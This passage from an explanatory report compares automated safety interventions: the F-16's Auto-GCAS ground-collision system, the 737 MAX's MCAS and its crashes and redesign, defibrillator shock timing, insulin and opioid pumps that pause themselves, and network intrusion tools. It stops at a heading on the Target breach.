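Engineers began work on Auto-GCAS in 1984, on an experimental F-16. Niedober and colleagues report that the first version worked only in a limited range of flight conditions and measured the distance to the ground with a radar altimeter. Versions built from 1990 to 1992 used a digital terrain map instead. Until 1997, the system served as support equipment for other tests, not as a main line of research.

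Air Force funding ran out in 1996, so the team looked abroad, and Sweden joined. The partners ran flight tests in 1997 to learn when pilots would consider a recovery a nuisance. In 1998 they tested a version that worked across the F-16's full range of flight.

The Air Force still took years to adopt Auto-GCAS. In May 2003, the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A Pentagon safety council studied fighter and attack aircraft in 2005 and 2006 and found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed, despite the many ground warning systems added. The council concluded that fighters could meet the Secretary's target only with Auto-GCAS. According to Air Combat Command, Mapes, who wrote the study, estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

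Niedober and colleagues credit warning systems with significantly reducing ground collisions in aviation generally, but argue that the systems had reached diminishing returns. Pilots turned them off because of nuisance warnings. An unconscious or disoriented pilot could not respond, and others misread the warning or made the wrong maneuver.

The council provided $2.5 million to start a new program. Air Combat Command reports that the program's tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force put the system into service on F-16s in 2014.

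Attitudes within the Air Force, as well as money and technology, help explain the delay. *Distrust of Automation*, a set of slides that the US Air Force cleared for public release in 2017, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues found that combat systems often got funding ahead of safety systems, so supporters presented Auto-GCAS as both. Koltai, Ho and colleagues also reported a belief within the Air Force that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak." Anyone who thinks good pilots don't fly into the ground will blame each crash on the pilot and see little reason to buy a system that prevents it.

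### The nuisance budget

The 1997 tests used time to define a nuisance, whereas earlier attempts had used height above the ground. Pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated how anxious they had felt when they pulled up, which showed whether they had done so earlier or later than they meant to.

The researchers compared each pilot's choice with the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest recovery would just clear the ground. Pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive, meaning that it used much of the aircraft's ability to maneuver, and started no more than about 1.5 seconds before that moment. They considered earlier recoveries a nuisance. This interval of about 1.5 seconds is the nuisance budget.

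The last moment depends on the aircraft, its speed and its dive angle, but Niedober and colleagues report that the 1.5 seconds stays the same. At 600 mph, an aircraft flies 1,320 feet in that time. The 1.5 seconds also has to allow for the system's own errors. The map, the position sensors or the model of the recovery could be slightly wrong, so the system must start early enough to clear the ground even if they are. Better maps and sensors let it wait longer.

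A warning cannot meet the same standard. Earlier research had found that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A machine that flies the recovery itself doesn't need that time, but a warning must sound at least two seconds before the last moment to begin the recovery, which is at least half a second too early for the pilot to welcome it. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free ground warning for these pilots.

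Waiting also makes the monitor more accurate, because pilots who know where the ground is have more time to pull up. In an invented example, the pilot has passed out in one of 1,000 dives toward the ground. Of the other pilots, 100 are still diving when three seconds remain, but only three when 1.5 seconds remain. A warning at three seconds would be right once in 101 times, and an automatic recovery at 1.5 seconds once in four. The later decision is more accurate because most of the potential false positives have gone, not because the detector predicts the aircraft's path any better.

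The sepsis model in Michigan and the air traffic alerts often flagged problems that people had already dealt with. Auto-GCAS largely avoids this because it acts so late that a conscious pilot will normally have pulled up already.

A monitor can wait like this only if it accounts for how long its action takes. Uber's car also waited, but when the wait ended it was too close to Herzberg to stop within its braking limits. Auto-GCAS continually calculates how much room it needs to recover and starts recovering while there is still enough.

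### What the test pilots and engineers thought

Before Auto-GCAS reached ordinary squadrons, Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. They asked the pilots for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Although pilots train to make life-or-death decisions for themselves, about two-thirds chose level 7, at which the computer acts without waiting for a veto and then tells the person. The pilots with the least experience of the system chose the lowest levels.

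Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of the system's engineers the same question, and 80 percent chose level 7. When the engineers guessed what pilots would say, level 7 was again the most common answer, at 46 percent. The researchers concluded from this agreement that the engineers understood what the pilots needed.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots said it never acted sooner than they would have. They also knew from tests how reliable it was, and they recognized its maneuver, leveling the wings and pulling up, from their own training.

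Most of them had trusted Auto-GCAS too little at first. As they gained experience, their marks on a graph of trust against capability moved toward the line where the two match, and ended slightly below it. The engineers' marks did the same. Both groups called their remaining doubt healthy skepticism.

However, the people interviewed were unusually favorable to the system. They had helped to develop or test it, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have biased the results. Several pilots said Auto-GCAS would benefit their colleagues but didn't mention any benefit to themselves. The interviewers also heard false rumors, including stories of crashes in which the system supposedly hadn't worked, though none of the crashed aircraft had carried it.

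Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how people fly, and one admitted to feeling more comfortable flying lower with it. If pilots take more risks because they expect the system to save them, some of its benefit disappears.

The same concern lay behind a dispute about the display. As the aircraft nears the ground, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other, meeting when 1.5 seconds remain and the automatic recovery begins. Supporters said the arrowheads let pilots see a recovery coming and make their own first. Opponents feared pilots would use them to judge how low they could go. Most pilots who tested the system during development wanted the arrowheads off by default, while most who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

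Pilots can also turn off the whole system. The off switch protects them if the system goes wrong, but it also raises the potential harm of every false intervention. In the threshold rule, C covers the harm from one needless action. If that action also leads a pilot to switch the system off, C should include the crashes the system can then no longer prevent.

### Aircraft saved, and where the system falls short

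AFRL credited Auto-GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. Its later page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The highest count is 12 F-16s and three F-22s as of 2022, which The Aviationist was still reporting in November 2025. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) lists one fewer F-16.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes the three F-22 incidents. In one, in Alaska in June 2020, a disoriented pilot rolled past the vertical and dived at about 600 mph. The system took over, and the recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground. The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, count this as a save.

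The Safety Center also counts two incidents that Lockheed Martin does not. Over the Pacific in 2021, the system pulled a jet out of a dive while its pilot was looking for another aircraft. Over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft without help, so that incident is evidence for a good warning rather than for automatic control. The F-22's version is also simpler, because it treats a minimum altitude set by the pilot as the ground. This leaves more room to argue about whether the jet would have crashed.

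The absence of crashes is less open to interpretation. According to the FAA VAIL Project's page, no F-16 with Auto-GCAS had flown into the ground in the more than eight years since its installation. Such crashes had accounted for a large share of F-16 losses, so this is strong evidence that the system works.

Much less public information is available about needless recoveries in service. In *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* (Giardina, 2016), Joseph Lyons, a member of both research teams, said that the system "does not interfere very often." His team was studying the cases where it did so that the developers could improve the system.

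Auto-GCAS also has known gaps. Its designers expected that it would have prevented up to 98 percent of past ground collisions. It offers no protection when a failure has made it shut itself down, or during phases of flight in which it must not act. Popular Science reports that about a third of F-16s didn't have it.

Adapting the idea to slower aircraft has proved difficult. Fighters can climb steeply, so they need only one escape maneuver. The FAA VAIL Project explains that small civilian aircraft climb poorly but can turn quickly, so their version of the system must choose whether to climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

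*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a NASA version of the system tuned for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated conditions, this version prevented 98.5 percent of collisions, about the same share as the F-16 system. The researchers then ran it on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, and it would have intervened needlessly on over 30 percent of them, especially near airports. Most private pilots would surely switch it off within a few flights. A test that measured only how many collisions it prevented would have made it look ready for use.

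The US Marine Corps tested for both kinds of error before adopting a related system for its older F/A-18 jets. This one warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond in time. According to NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025), 16 of the program's 64 test flights checked for false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Burchett, who commanded one of the test squadrons, said the team had to be certain that the system would not "take action when it shouldn't." The Marines planned to begin installing it in early 2026. Aviation Week reports that the Navy will also begin installing Auto-GCAS itself on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

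### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings produce extra lift, and the force the pilot needs on the control column to raise the nose further drops below the minimum that certification rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

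MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The US House transportation committee traced its history in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The first version was for unusual high-speed maneuvers. It required both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has to move further at low speeds to have the same effect.

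The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Without the g-force condition, MCAS needed no other evidence that the nose was too high. A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing the control column's electric trim switch, which also moves the stabilizer. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees again, and it could repeat this any number of times.

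### Two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, and the airline's maintenance staff had installed it shortly before the crash.

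The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the previous evening. That crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. Their written report left out much of what had happened, so the next crew did not know what to expect.

On Flight 610, the control column shook right after takeoff to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain corrected it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too short to offset each push, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

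After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for cutting power to the stabilizer. According to the House committee, the FAA estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Soon after takeoff, its left sensor showed an angle of about 75 degrees while the right showed about 15. The pilots cut the power to the stabilizer, as the procedure required. They then had to move it with a hand-turned wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

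Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau concluded in its final report (2022) that MCAS caused the crash. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power. The trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. The pilots' mistakes may therefore have mattered, but the automation had created the emergency in which they made them.

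### How Boeing misjudged the risk

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognize an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it within seconds. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) reports that Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to handle, without the shaking column and conflicting instruments that the failure would also produce. The crews of the two flights had to find the cause of the dive among several alarms, most of which indicated other problems.

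The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result to be catastrophic.

Airline pilots were even less prepared, because most had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's permission. The company also wanted to keep regulators from requiring simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did. An alert meant to tell crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, because Boeing's software mistakenly enabled it only on those with an optional display.

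The threshold rule from the start of this report suggests that MCAS should never have had so much authority on the evidence of one sensor. Airliners very rarely reach the angles at which it was meant to operate, so even an uncommon sensor fault could account for a large share of its activations, which makes p low. H was probably small too. After flight tests, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2021) said that the 737 MAX was stable even without MCAS, whose purpose was to make the controls feel as regulations required. But C turned out to be the loss of everyone on board.

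Boeing thought C was much smaller because it expected pilots to undo each activation. Uber had made a similar assumption about its operator. Both companies counted on a person to catch the machine's mistake but gave that person little help recognizing it.

As in Tempe, the only person criminally charged was comparatively junior. US prosecutors accused Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

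### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA let it return in November 2020 and described the new MCAS in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). There are three main changes:

- **Two sensors.** The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.
- **One activation.** MCAS acts once each time the angle becomes too high. It can't act again until the sensors have shown a return to a normal angle.
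- **Limited force.** MCAS can't move the stabilizer so far that the pilot is unable to control the nose with the column alone.

Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert work on every aircraft, and the FAA required pilots to practice in a simulator before flying the 737 MAX again.

The second change would have helped even with a single sensor. Pushing the nose down lowers the reading from a working sensor, but a broken one may keep showing a high angle whatever the aircraft does. The old MCAS pushed again when the reading stayed high, even though the unchanged reading was evidence that the sensor was wrong. The new version pushes once and then waits for the reading to fall.

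The third change protects against faults that nobody has foreseen. Designers can't list every way a monitor might be wrong, but they can make sure that a pilot can always overpower it.

### Why one was trusted and the other was not

| | Auto-GCAS | MCAS before the crashes | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor data | Does nothing if it detects a failure | Acts on one sensor | Switches off if two sensors disagree |
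| Limits on the action | Stops when clear of the ground; pilot can interrupt | 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on repeats | One activation, which the pilot can overpower |
| What pilots know | Squadrons brief them; display shows when it will act | Not in the manual | In the manual; simulator training required |
| Tests for false interventions | Flight tests set the nuisance limit | Simulated without the other alarms | Simulated sensor failures with airline crews |

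Auto-GCAS maneuvers far more violently than MCAS did, so the strength of an action is a poor measure of its danger. A pilot can feel a 5-g pull, knows what it is for, and regains control within seconds, with the aircraft pointing away from the ground. MCAS moved the stabilizer gradually, for up to about nine seconds at a time, and left the aircraft harder to control after each activation that the pilot didn't fully reverse. Boeing limited the size of each movement but not the total, and two full movements in a row were enough to take the stabilizer most of the way to its limit.

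Fighter pilots had more influence over the design of Auto-GCAS than airline pilots had over MCAS. They could switch Auto-GCAS off, had resisted it for years, and took part in the tests that decided when it would act. Its engineers had to win them over by reducing false interventions. Airline pilots could not object to MCAS because they didn't know about it, and Boeing had a financial reason not to tell them. Boeing therefore avoided the kind of resistance that had slowed Auto-GCAS, but it also missed the questions that skeptical pilots would have asked about the single sensor.

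The redesigned MCAS turns off when its two sensors disagree, a rule much like "do no harm." The disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so a single sensor failure disables MCAS. That is acceptable because the aircraft flies safely without it. A third independent source would matter much more for a monitor whose absence could be fatal, because the system could ignore the faulty reading and keep working.

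## Defibrillators and insulin pumps that act without asking

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) can't simply switch itself off when its readings are uncertain, as the redesigned MCAS does, because a patient whose heart has stopped pumping may die within minutes. The device sits under the skin and monitors the heart's rhythm, usually through wires. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it treats the rhythm immediately, as the patient may already be unconscious and alone.

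Cardiologists therefore accept that the device must act alone. They have argued instead about how much evidence it should need first.

### How a defibrillator decides to shock

An ICD looks for two fast rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers. Ventricular fibrillation stops the heart from pumping blood, while ventricular tachycardia ranges from harmless to fatal. The device works through four steps:

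1. **Rate.** It checks whether the heart is beating faster than a limit set by the doctor.
2. **Duration.** It checks whether the fast rhythm lasts for a set number of seconds or beats.
3. **Rhythm discrimination.** It looks for signs that the fast rhythm started elsewhere. Exercise speeds up the heart gradually, for example, and atrial fibrillation, which starts in the upper chambers, makes the beat irregular.
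4. **Treatment.** It often tries antitachycardia pacing first, a burst of small electrical pulses that can end a tachycardia painlessly. If that fails, it gives a shock.

Doctors can set several rate zones, with a shorter wait for faster rhythms. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes the ADVANCE III trial, which compared two waits. One setting required 18 of 24 heartbeat intervals to be fast, and the other required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, these settings take at least 5.4 and 9 seconds, respectively.

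### What a needless shock does

A shock is inappropriate when the defibrillator gives it for something other than a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The patient is often awake, and the shock is painful and frightening.

Inappropriate shocks may also be dangerous. According to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, fast rhythms from the upper chambers caused more than 80 percent of inappropriate shocks in an earlier trial, MADIT II, and patients who received such shocks had twice the risk of death. Shocks can weaken the heart muscle, set off new abnormal rhythms and lead to blood clots. But atrial fibrillation, one of these fast rhythms, is more common in sicker patients, so the shocks may not have caused all the extra deaths.

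Doctors used to program ICDs to act fast. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that doctors knew this led to more inappropriate shocks, but thought it necessary to keep patients from deteriorating or dying suddenly.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that belief in MADIT-RIT, a randomized trial published in 2012. Its 1,500 patients were at risk of a dangerous ventricular rhythm but had not yet had one. The researchers assigned each patient to one of three defibrillator settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

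| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | no treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Had inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

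"Therapy" here means pacing or a shock. Compared with the conventional setting, the high-rate setting reduced the risk of a first inappropriate therapy by 79 percent and the risk of death by 55 percent. The delayed setting reduced these risks by 76 and 44 percent, though its effect on deaths narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients in the three groups were about equally likely to faint. Fainting would be expected to increase if the devices were waiting too long.

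Appropriate therapy also became much rarer. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) infers from the results that the conventional devices had correctly identified many ventricular tachycardias that would have ended on their own. Most true alarms for ventricular tachycardia in the San Francisco hospital were also for short episodes.

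Counting correct detections therefore exaggerates how much good an ICD does. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, a review of wearable defibrillators, argues more generally that ending an abnormal rhythm shows that the device worked, but not that the patient would otherwise have died.

### Why waiting might save lives

Waiting gives a harmless rhythm time to end and the device more data to analyze. Requiring a faster rhythm before treatment also excludes many false positives, because rhythms from the upper chambers less often drive the lower ones above 200 beats a minute. Both changes make it more likely that a rhythm the device treats is dangerous. Auto-GCAS also gains accuracy by waiting, but it can calculate the last safe moment to act. An ICD can't, so doctors had to test different delays to find suitable ones.

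It is less clear why fewer patients died. Avoiding needless shocks, the obvious explanation, could hardly account for 18 fewer deaths with the high-rate setting, because most of the therapies that the new settings prevented were pacing. In the conventional group, the first inappropriate therapy was pacing for 85 patients and a shock for only 20. It was a shock for 11 patients in the high-rate group and 13 in the delayed group.

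The American College of Cardiology suggests that pacing may also do harm. It can speed up a tachycardia or turn it into fibrillation. The college called the trial's results "hypothesis generating." *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later analysis by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, still described the cause of the lower mortality as incompletely evaluated. Only 71 patients in the trial died, so chance may also have exaggerated the benefit.

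There is stronger evidence that waiting is safe. In ADVANCE III, patients with the longer duration had fewer inappropriate shocks and were no more likely to faint. PREPARE, an earlier nonrandomized study, used more lenient settings in 700 patients. In the first year, 9 percent received a shock, compared with 17 percent in previous trials, and the study found no increase in fainting from abnormal rhythms. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 3.5 percent a year received appropriate therapy and 2 percent inappropriate therapy, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting.

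In an editorial on MADIT-RIT that Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to favor "waiting for certainty of detection" over speed. He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms, but expected more patients to survive overall.

Guidelines have adopted much of this advice. In 2015, four heart rhythm societies jointly recommended that devices for patients like those in MADIT-RIT wait at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, before treating a rhythm, and treat none slower than 185 to 200 beats a minute. European guidelines from 2022 keep the same durations and set the lowest rate at 188. In Japan, according to *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, doctors were advised after the trial to set devices to treat rhythms above 200 to 250 beats a minute and, for slower rhythms down to 170, either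 to wait 60 seconds before treating or only to monitor. Doctors can reprogram older devices without surgery.

### Insulin pumps and the alarms people sleep through

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, and many get it from a small pump they wear all day. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, coma and death. A sensor under the skin can measure glucose every few minutes and sound an alarm when it falls too low. The person can then eat something sugary and stop the pump.

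A sleeping person may not wake to an alarm. Bruce Buckingham and colleagues filmed children and teenagers sleeping with glucose sensors, and reported in 2005 that the sleepers woke for only 29 percent of individual alarms. Sleep also hides the shakiness and sweating that would warn someone during the day. Richard Bergenstal, a diabetes specialist, told Today's Medical Developments in 2013 that people are "likely to be unaware of symptoms because they are asleep."

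Medtronic, a medical device maker, built a pump that stops delivering insulin, without requiring confirmation, when the sensor reading reaches a preset limit. Delivery resumes after two hours unless the person restarts it sooner. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested the pump in a randomized trial called ASPIRE In-Home, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*.

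The trial had 247 patients aged 16 to 70. All had experienced at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week trial period. For three months, 121 used a pump that could suspend insulin and 126 used one that could only warn them. The suspending pumps initially stopped insulin when glucose reached 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and patients had to leave the feature on from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.

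| | Suspending pump | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose episodes at night, per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average severity of an episode (depth × duration) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Share of night readings below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Severe episodes in three months | 0 | 4 |
| Change in glycated hemoglobin | 0.00 points | −0.04 points |

Glycated hemoglobin reflects average glucose over the previous few months, so the small difference in the last row means the pauses did not noticeably worsen overall control. A severe episode meant a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help. If the pumps had made no difference, all four severe episodes would still have fallen in the warning-only group about one time in 15, so the trial doesn't establish that suspension prevents them. The evidence that it prevents milder episodes is much stronger. Medtronic paid for the trial and employed some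 of its researchers.

The pauses also show how often an alarm alone might have failed. The pump stopped about three times every four nights. Patients could end a pause themselves, and 43 percent of the night pauses lasted less than five minutes. But about one in five lasted the full two hours, and 111 of the 121 patients had at least one of these long pauses. Some may have woken and chosen to leave the pump off, but many probably slept on.

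### Why a pause was the first power granted

A needless pause does little harm because glucose rises slowly without insulin. In ASPIRE In-Home, the average reading was 93 mg/dL at the end of the long night pauses and 169 two hours later. At that point, 26 percent of readings were above 200, which is too high but rarely an emergency. No patient in either group developed ketoacidosis, the main danger, in which acids build up in the blood because the body has too little insulin.

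The two-hour limit keeps the harm of an unnecessary pause small. The sensors were off by an average of 13.6 percent, or about 10 mg/dL at the threshold, so some pauses must have begun when glucose was still acceptable. Under the C/(C + H) rule, a small C justifies acting on readings that uncertain. An automatic extra dose of insulin would have a much larger C, because a falsely high reading could trigger a dose that puts a sleeping person into a coma.

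European patients could use the suspending pump from 2009. The FDA was still reviewing the feature when the trial's results appeared, and approved it in September 2013. The agency moved faster on the next step, approving Medtronic's 670G in September 2016. This pump raises and lowers the background flow of insulin every few minutes. European approval followed in 2018. Users still had to enter their meals and confirm the larger doses that go with them.

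In December 2019, the FDA cleared Control-IQ, software for a rival pump made by Tandem. The software can also give extra doses to correct high glucose, but at most once an hour and at only 60 percent of the calculated amount. These limits follow Horvitz's advice to do less when the software is uncertain.

The companies thus let pumps withhold insulin years before they let them add it. By the time they took the second step, they had experience with the sensors and with people who slept while a pump acted. Defibrillators developed in the opposite order. The first ones, in 1980, could only shock, and gentler pacing came later. Untreated patients would have died while engineers developed a milder treatment. Starting with the action that is easiest to reverse makes sense only if that action also prevents much of the harm.

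### Opioid pumps in hospitals

After surgery, many patients use patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), in which they press a button on a pump to inject an opioid such as morphine. After each dose, pressing the button has no effect for a set time, usually 6 to 15 minutes. A patient who becomes too drowsy will normally stop pressing, which gives some protection against an overdose. But relatives sometimes press the button for the patient, staff can program the wrong dose, and some pumps deliver the drug continuously in the background.

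Opioids slow breathing, sometimes fatally. *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* (Fazio and Firestone, 2020) describes a 69-year-old man who was awake at 2:45 a.m. and unresponsive at 4:05. Nurses had checked him as often as his orders required. The paper cites an analysis of legal claims in which staff discovered the breathing problem within two hours of the last nursing check in 42 percent of cases.

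An opioid pump that pauses when breathing slows seems an obvious equivalent of an insulin pump that suspends delivery. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation called for such links between monitors and pumps in 2006, when at least one product already had this feature. The Alaris system, now made by BD, can connect an opioid pump to a capnograph, which measures breathing rate and exhaled carbon dioxide through a tube at the nose and mouth. In April 2025, the FDA cleared a version that can pause the opioid if the breathing rate goes outside set limits, a feature BD calls unique (FDA, 2025).

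Hospitals have to choose to use the pause. According to the training course *Alaris PCA module*, it works only if a compatible monitor is active on the same unit and the hospital has set limits. Staff can also turn off the pause while monitoring continues. In the example settings in BD's *PCA Pause Protocol and Alaris EtCO₂ Module alarm settings* (2020), an alarm sounds at 7 breaths a minute and the pump pauses the drug at 5 or 6. This gives staff a chance to respond first, but the pump pauses even if they don't.

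### Does pausing the opioid help?

*Clinical Experience with Capnography Monitoring for PCA Patients* (Maddox and Williams, 2012) describes two hospitals in Savannah, Georgia, with some of the longest experience of this monitoring. They began using capnographs with all intravenous PCA pumps in 2004. The first alarm limit, 10 breaths a minute, produced so many nuisance alarms that staff lowered it to 6. They also raised the carbon dioxide limit from 50 to 60 millimeters of mercury. In an earlier study of 178 PCA patients that the paper cites, 58 percent had breathed fewer than 10 times a minute for at least two minutes, so the original limit was bound to set off alarms for many patients who were in no serious danger.

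The hospitals had three serious breathing events in the two years before the change and none in more than 5,000 patients afterward. The result is encouraging, but such events are rare, and the hospitals also trained staff and had respiratory therapists check every patient. Maddox had received speaking fees from the companies that made the pump and the capnograph.

Another US hospital reduced severe opioid reactions from 3.08 to 0.64 per 10,000 patients, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Successfully Reducing Opioid-Related Adverse Events* (2020). It introduced the automatic pause alongside capnography, new orders, staff training and screening for sleep apnea. Neither hospital's experience can show how much the pause itself contributed.

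*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* (Sng, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested a different self-pausing pump on 19 women in Singapore. The pump used blood oxygen and heart rate instead of breathing rate. Fourteen women had at least one pause, and ten had an emergency stop that a nurse or doctor had to reset. None had a clinically significant breathing problem. Faulty readings or 15 seconds without any reading could trigger a pause.

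The women still had good pain relief. Their median pain score at rest was 0 out of 10 after a day, and all were satisfied with the pump. This suggests that needless pauses have little effect on patients' comfort, although the study was small and had no comparison group. It can't show whether the pauses prevented harm.

Pausing the pump also helps only to a limited extent, because it has no effect on the opioid already in the body. One Savannah patient was breathing only four times a minute even though the pump had not delivered a single dose. The drugs had come from surgery and recovery, so pausing the pump alone would not have helped. A respiratory therapist heard the alarm, roused the patient and encouraged deep breaths.

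The pause should help most when the pump would otherwise keep delivering the drug, such as after a programming error. In Savannah, someone programmed a morphine pump for 30 milligrams an hour and corrected it to 1 after a separate dose check gave a warning. If such an error got past the dose check, stopping the pump early could save a life.

### Reasons for and against the interlock

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) notes that devices that adjust treatment automatically can deliver it on time, prevent overdoses and reduce staff workload. It also tells manufacturers to plan for faulty sensor readings, lost connections, and users who trust the automation too much or lose their skills. BD warns hospitals that its capnograph is only an aid to assessing patients and must not serve as a monitor for stopped breathing.

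Hospitals object mainly to the monitor. An older commentary, PSNet's *PCA Overdose*, said that breathing monitors were often too expensive for ordinary wards or gave too many false alarms. Patients may also dislodge the monitor's tube or refuse to wear it. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* describes capnography as largely impractical for children after surgery, and found no randomized trials of how much monitoring children on opioid pumps need.

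These are reasons to question whether a ward should buy capnographs and how it should set them. They are weaker reasons to leave the pump's automatic pause off when patients already wear a capnograph. The nurse has to respond to the alarm either way, and if it is false, the patient usually loses only some pain relief until the nurse arrives. The main risk is that staff will assume the patient is safe after a pause and come more slowly. AAMI Foundation (2015) reports that two-thirds of hospital patients who stop breathing on opioids can't be resuscitated, so the pump should sound its alarm just as urgently after stopping the drug.

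## Network security tools left in alert-only mode

Companies often leave the software that watches their networks for intruders in alert-only mode, much as a hospital can own an opioid pump that pauses itself and leave the pause turned off.

An intrusion detection system examines a copy of the traffic on a network and raises an alert when something resembles an attack. An intrusion prevention system looks for the same things but sits in the path of the traffic, so it can stop a suspicious message before it arrives. Many products can do either job, and an administrator chooses which in the settings. Programs that scan individual computers offer a similar choice between reporting a suspicious file, deleting it, and quarantining it (moving it somewhere it can't run).

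Switching a network security tool from alert-only to blocking mode makes each false positive more disruptive, because it stops somebody's legitimate work instead of taking up a few minutes of an analyst's time. The false positive rate stays the same because the detector doesn't change.

### The Target breach

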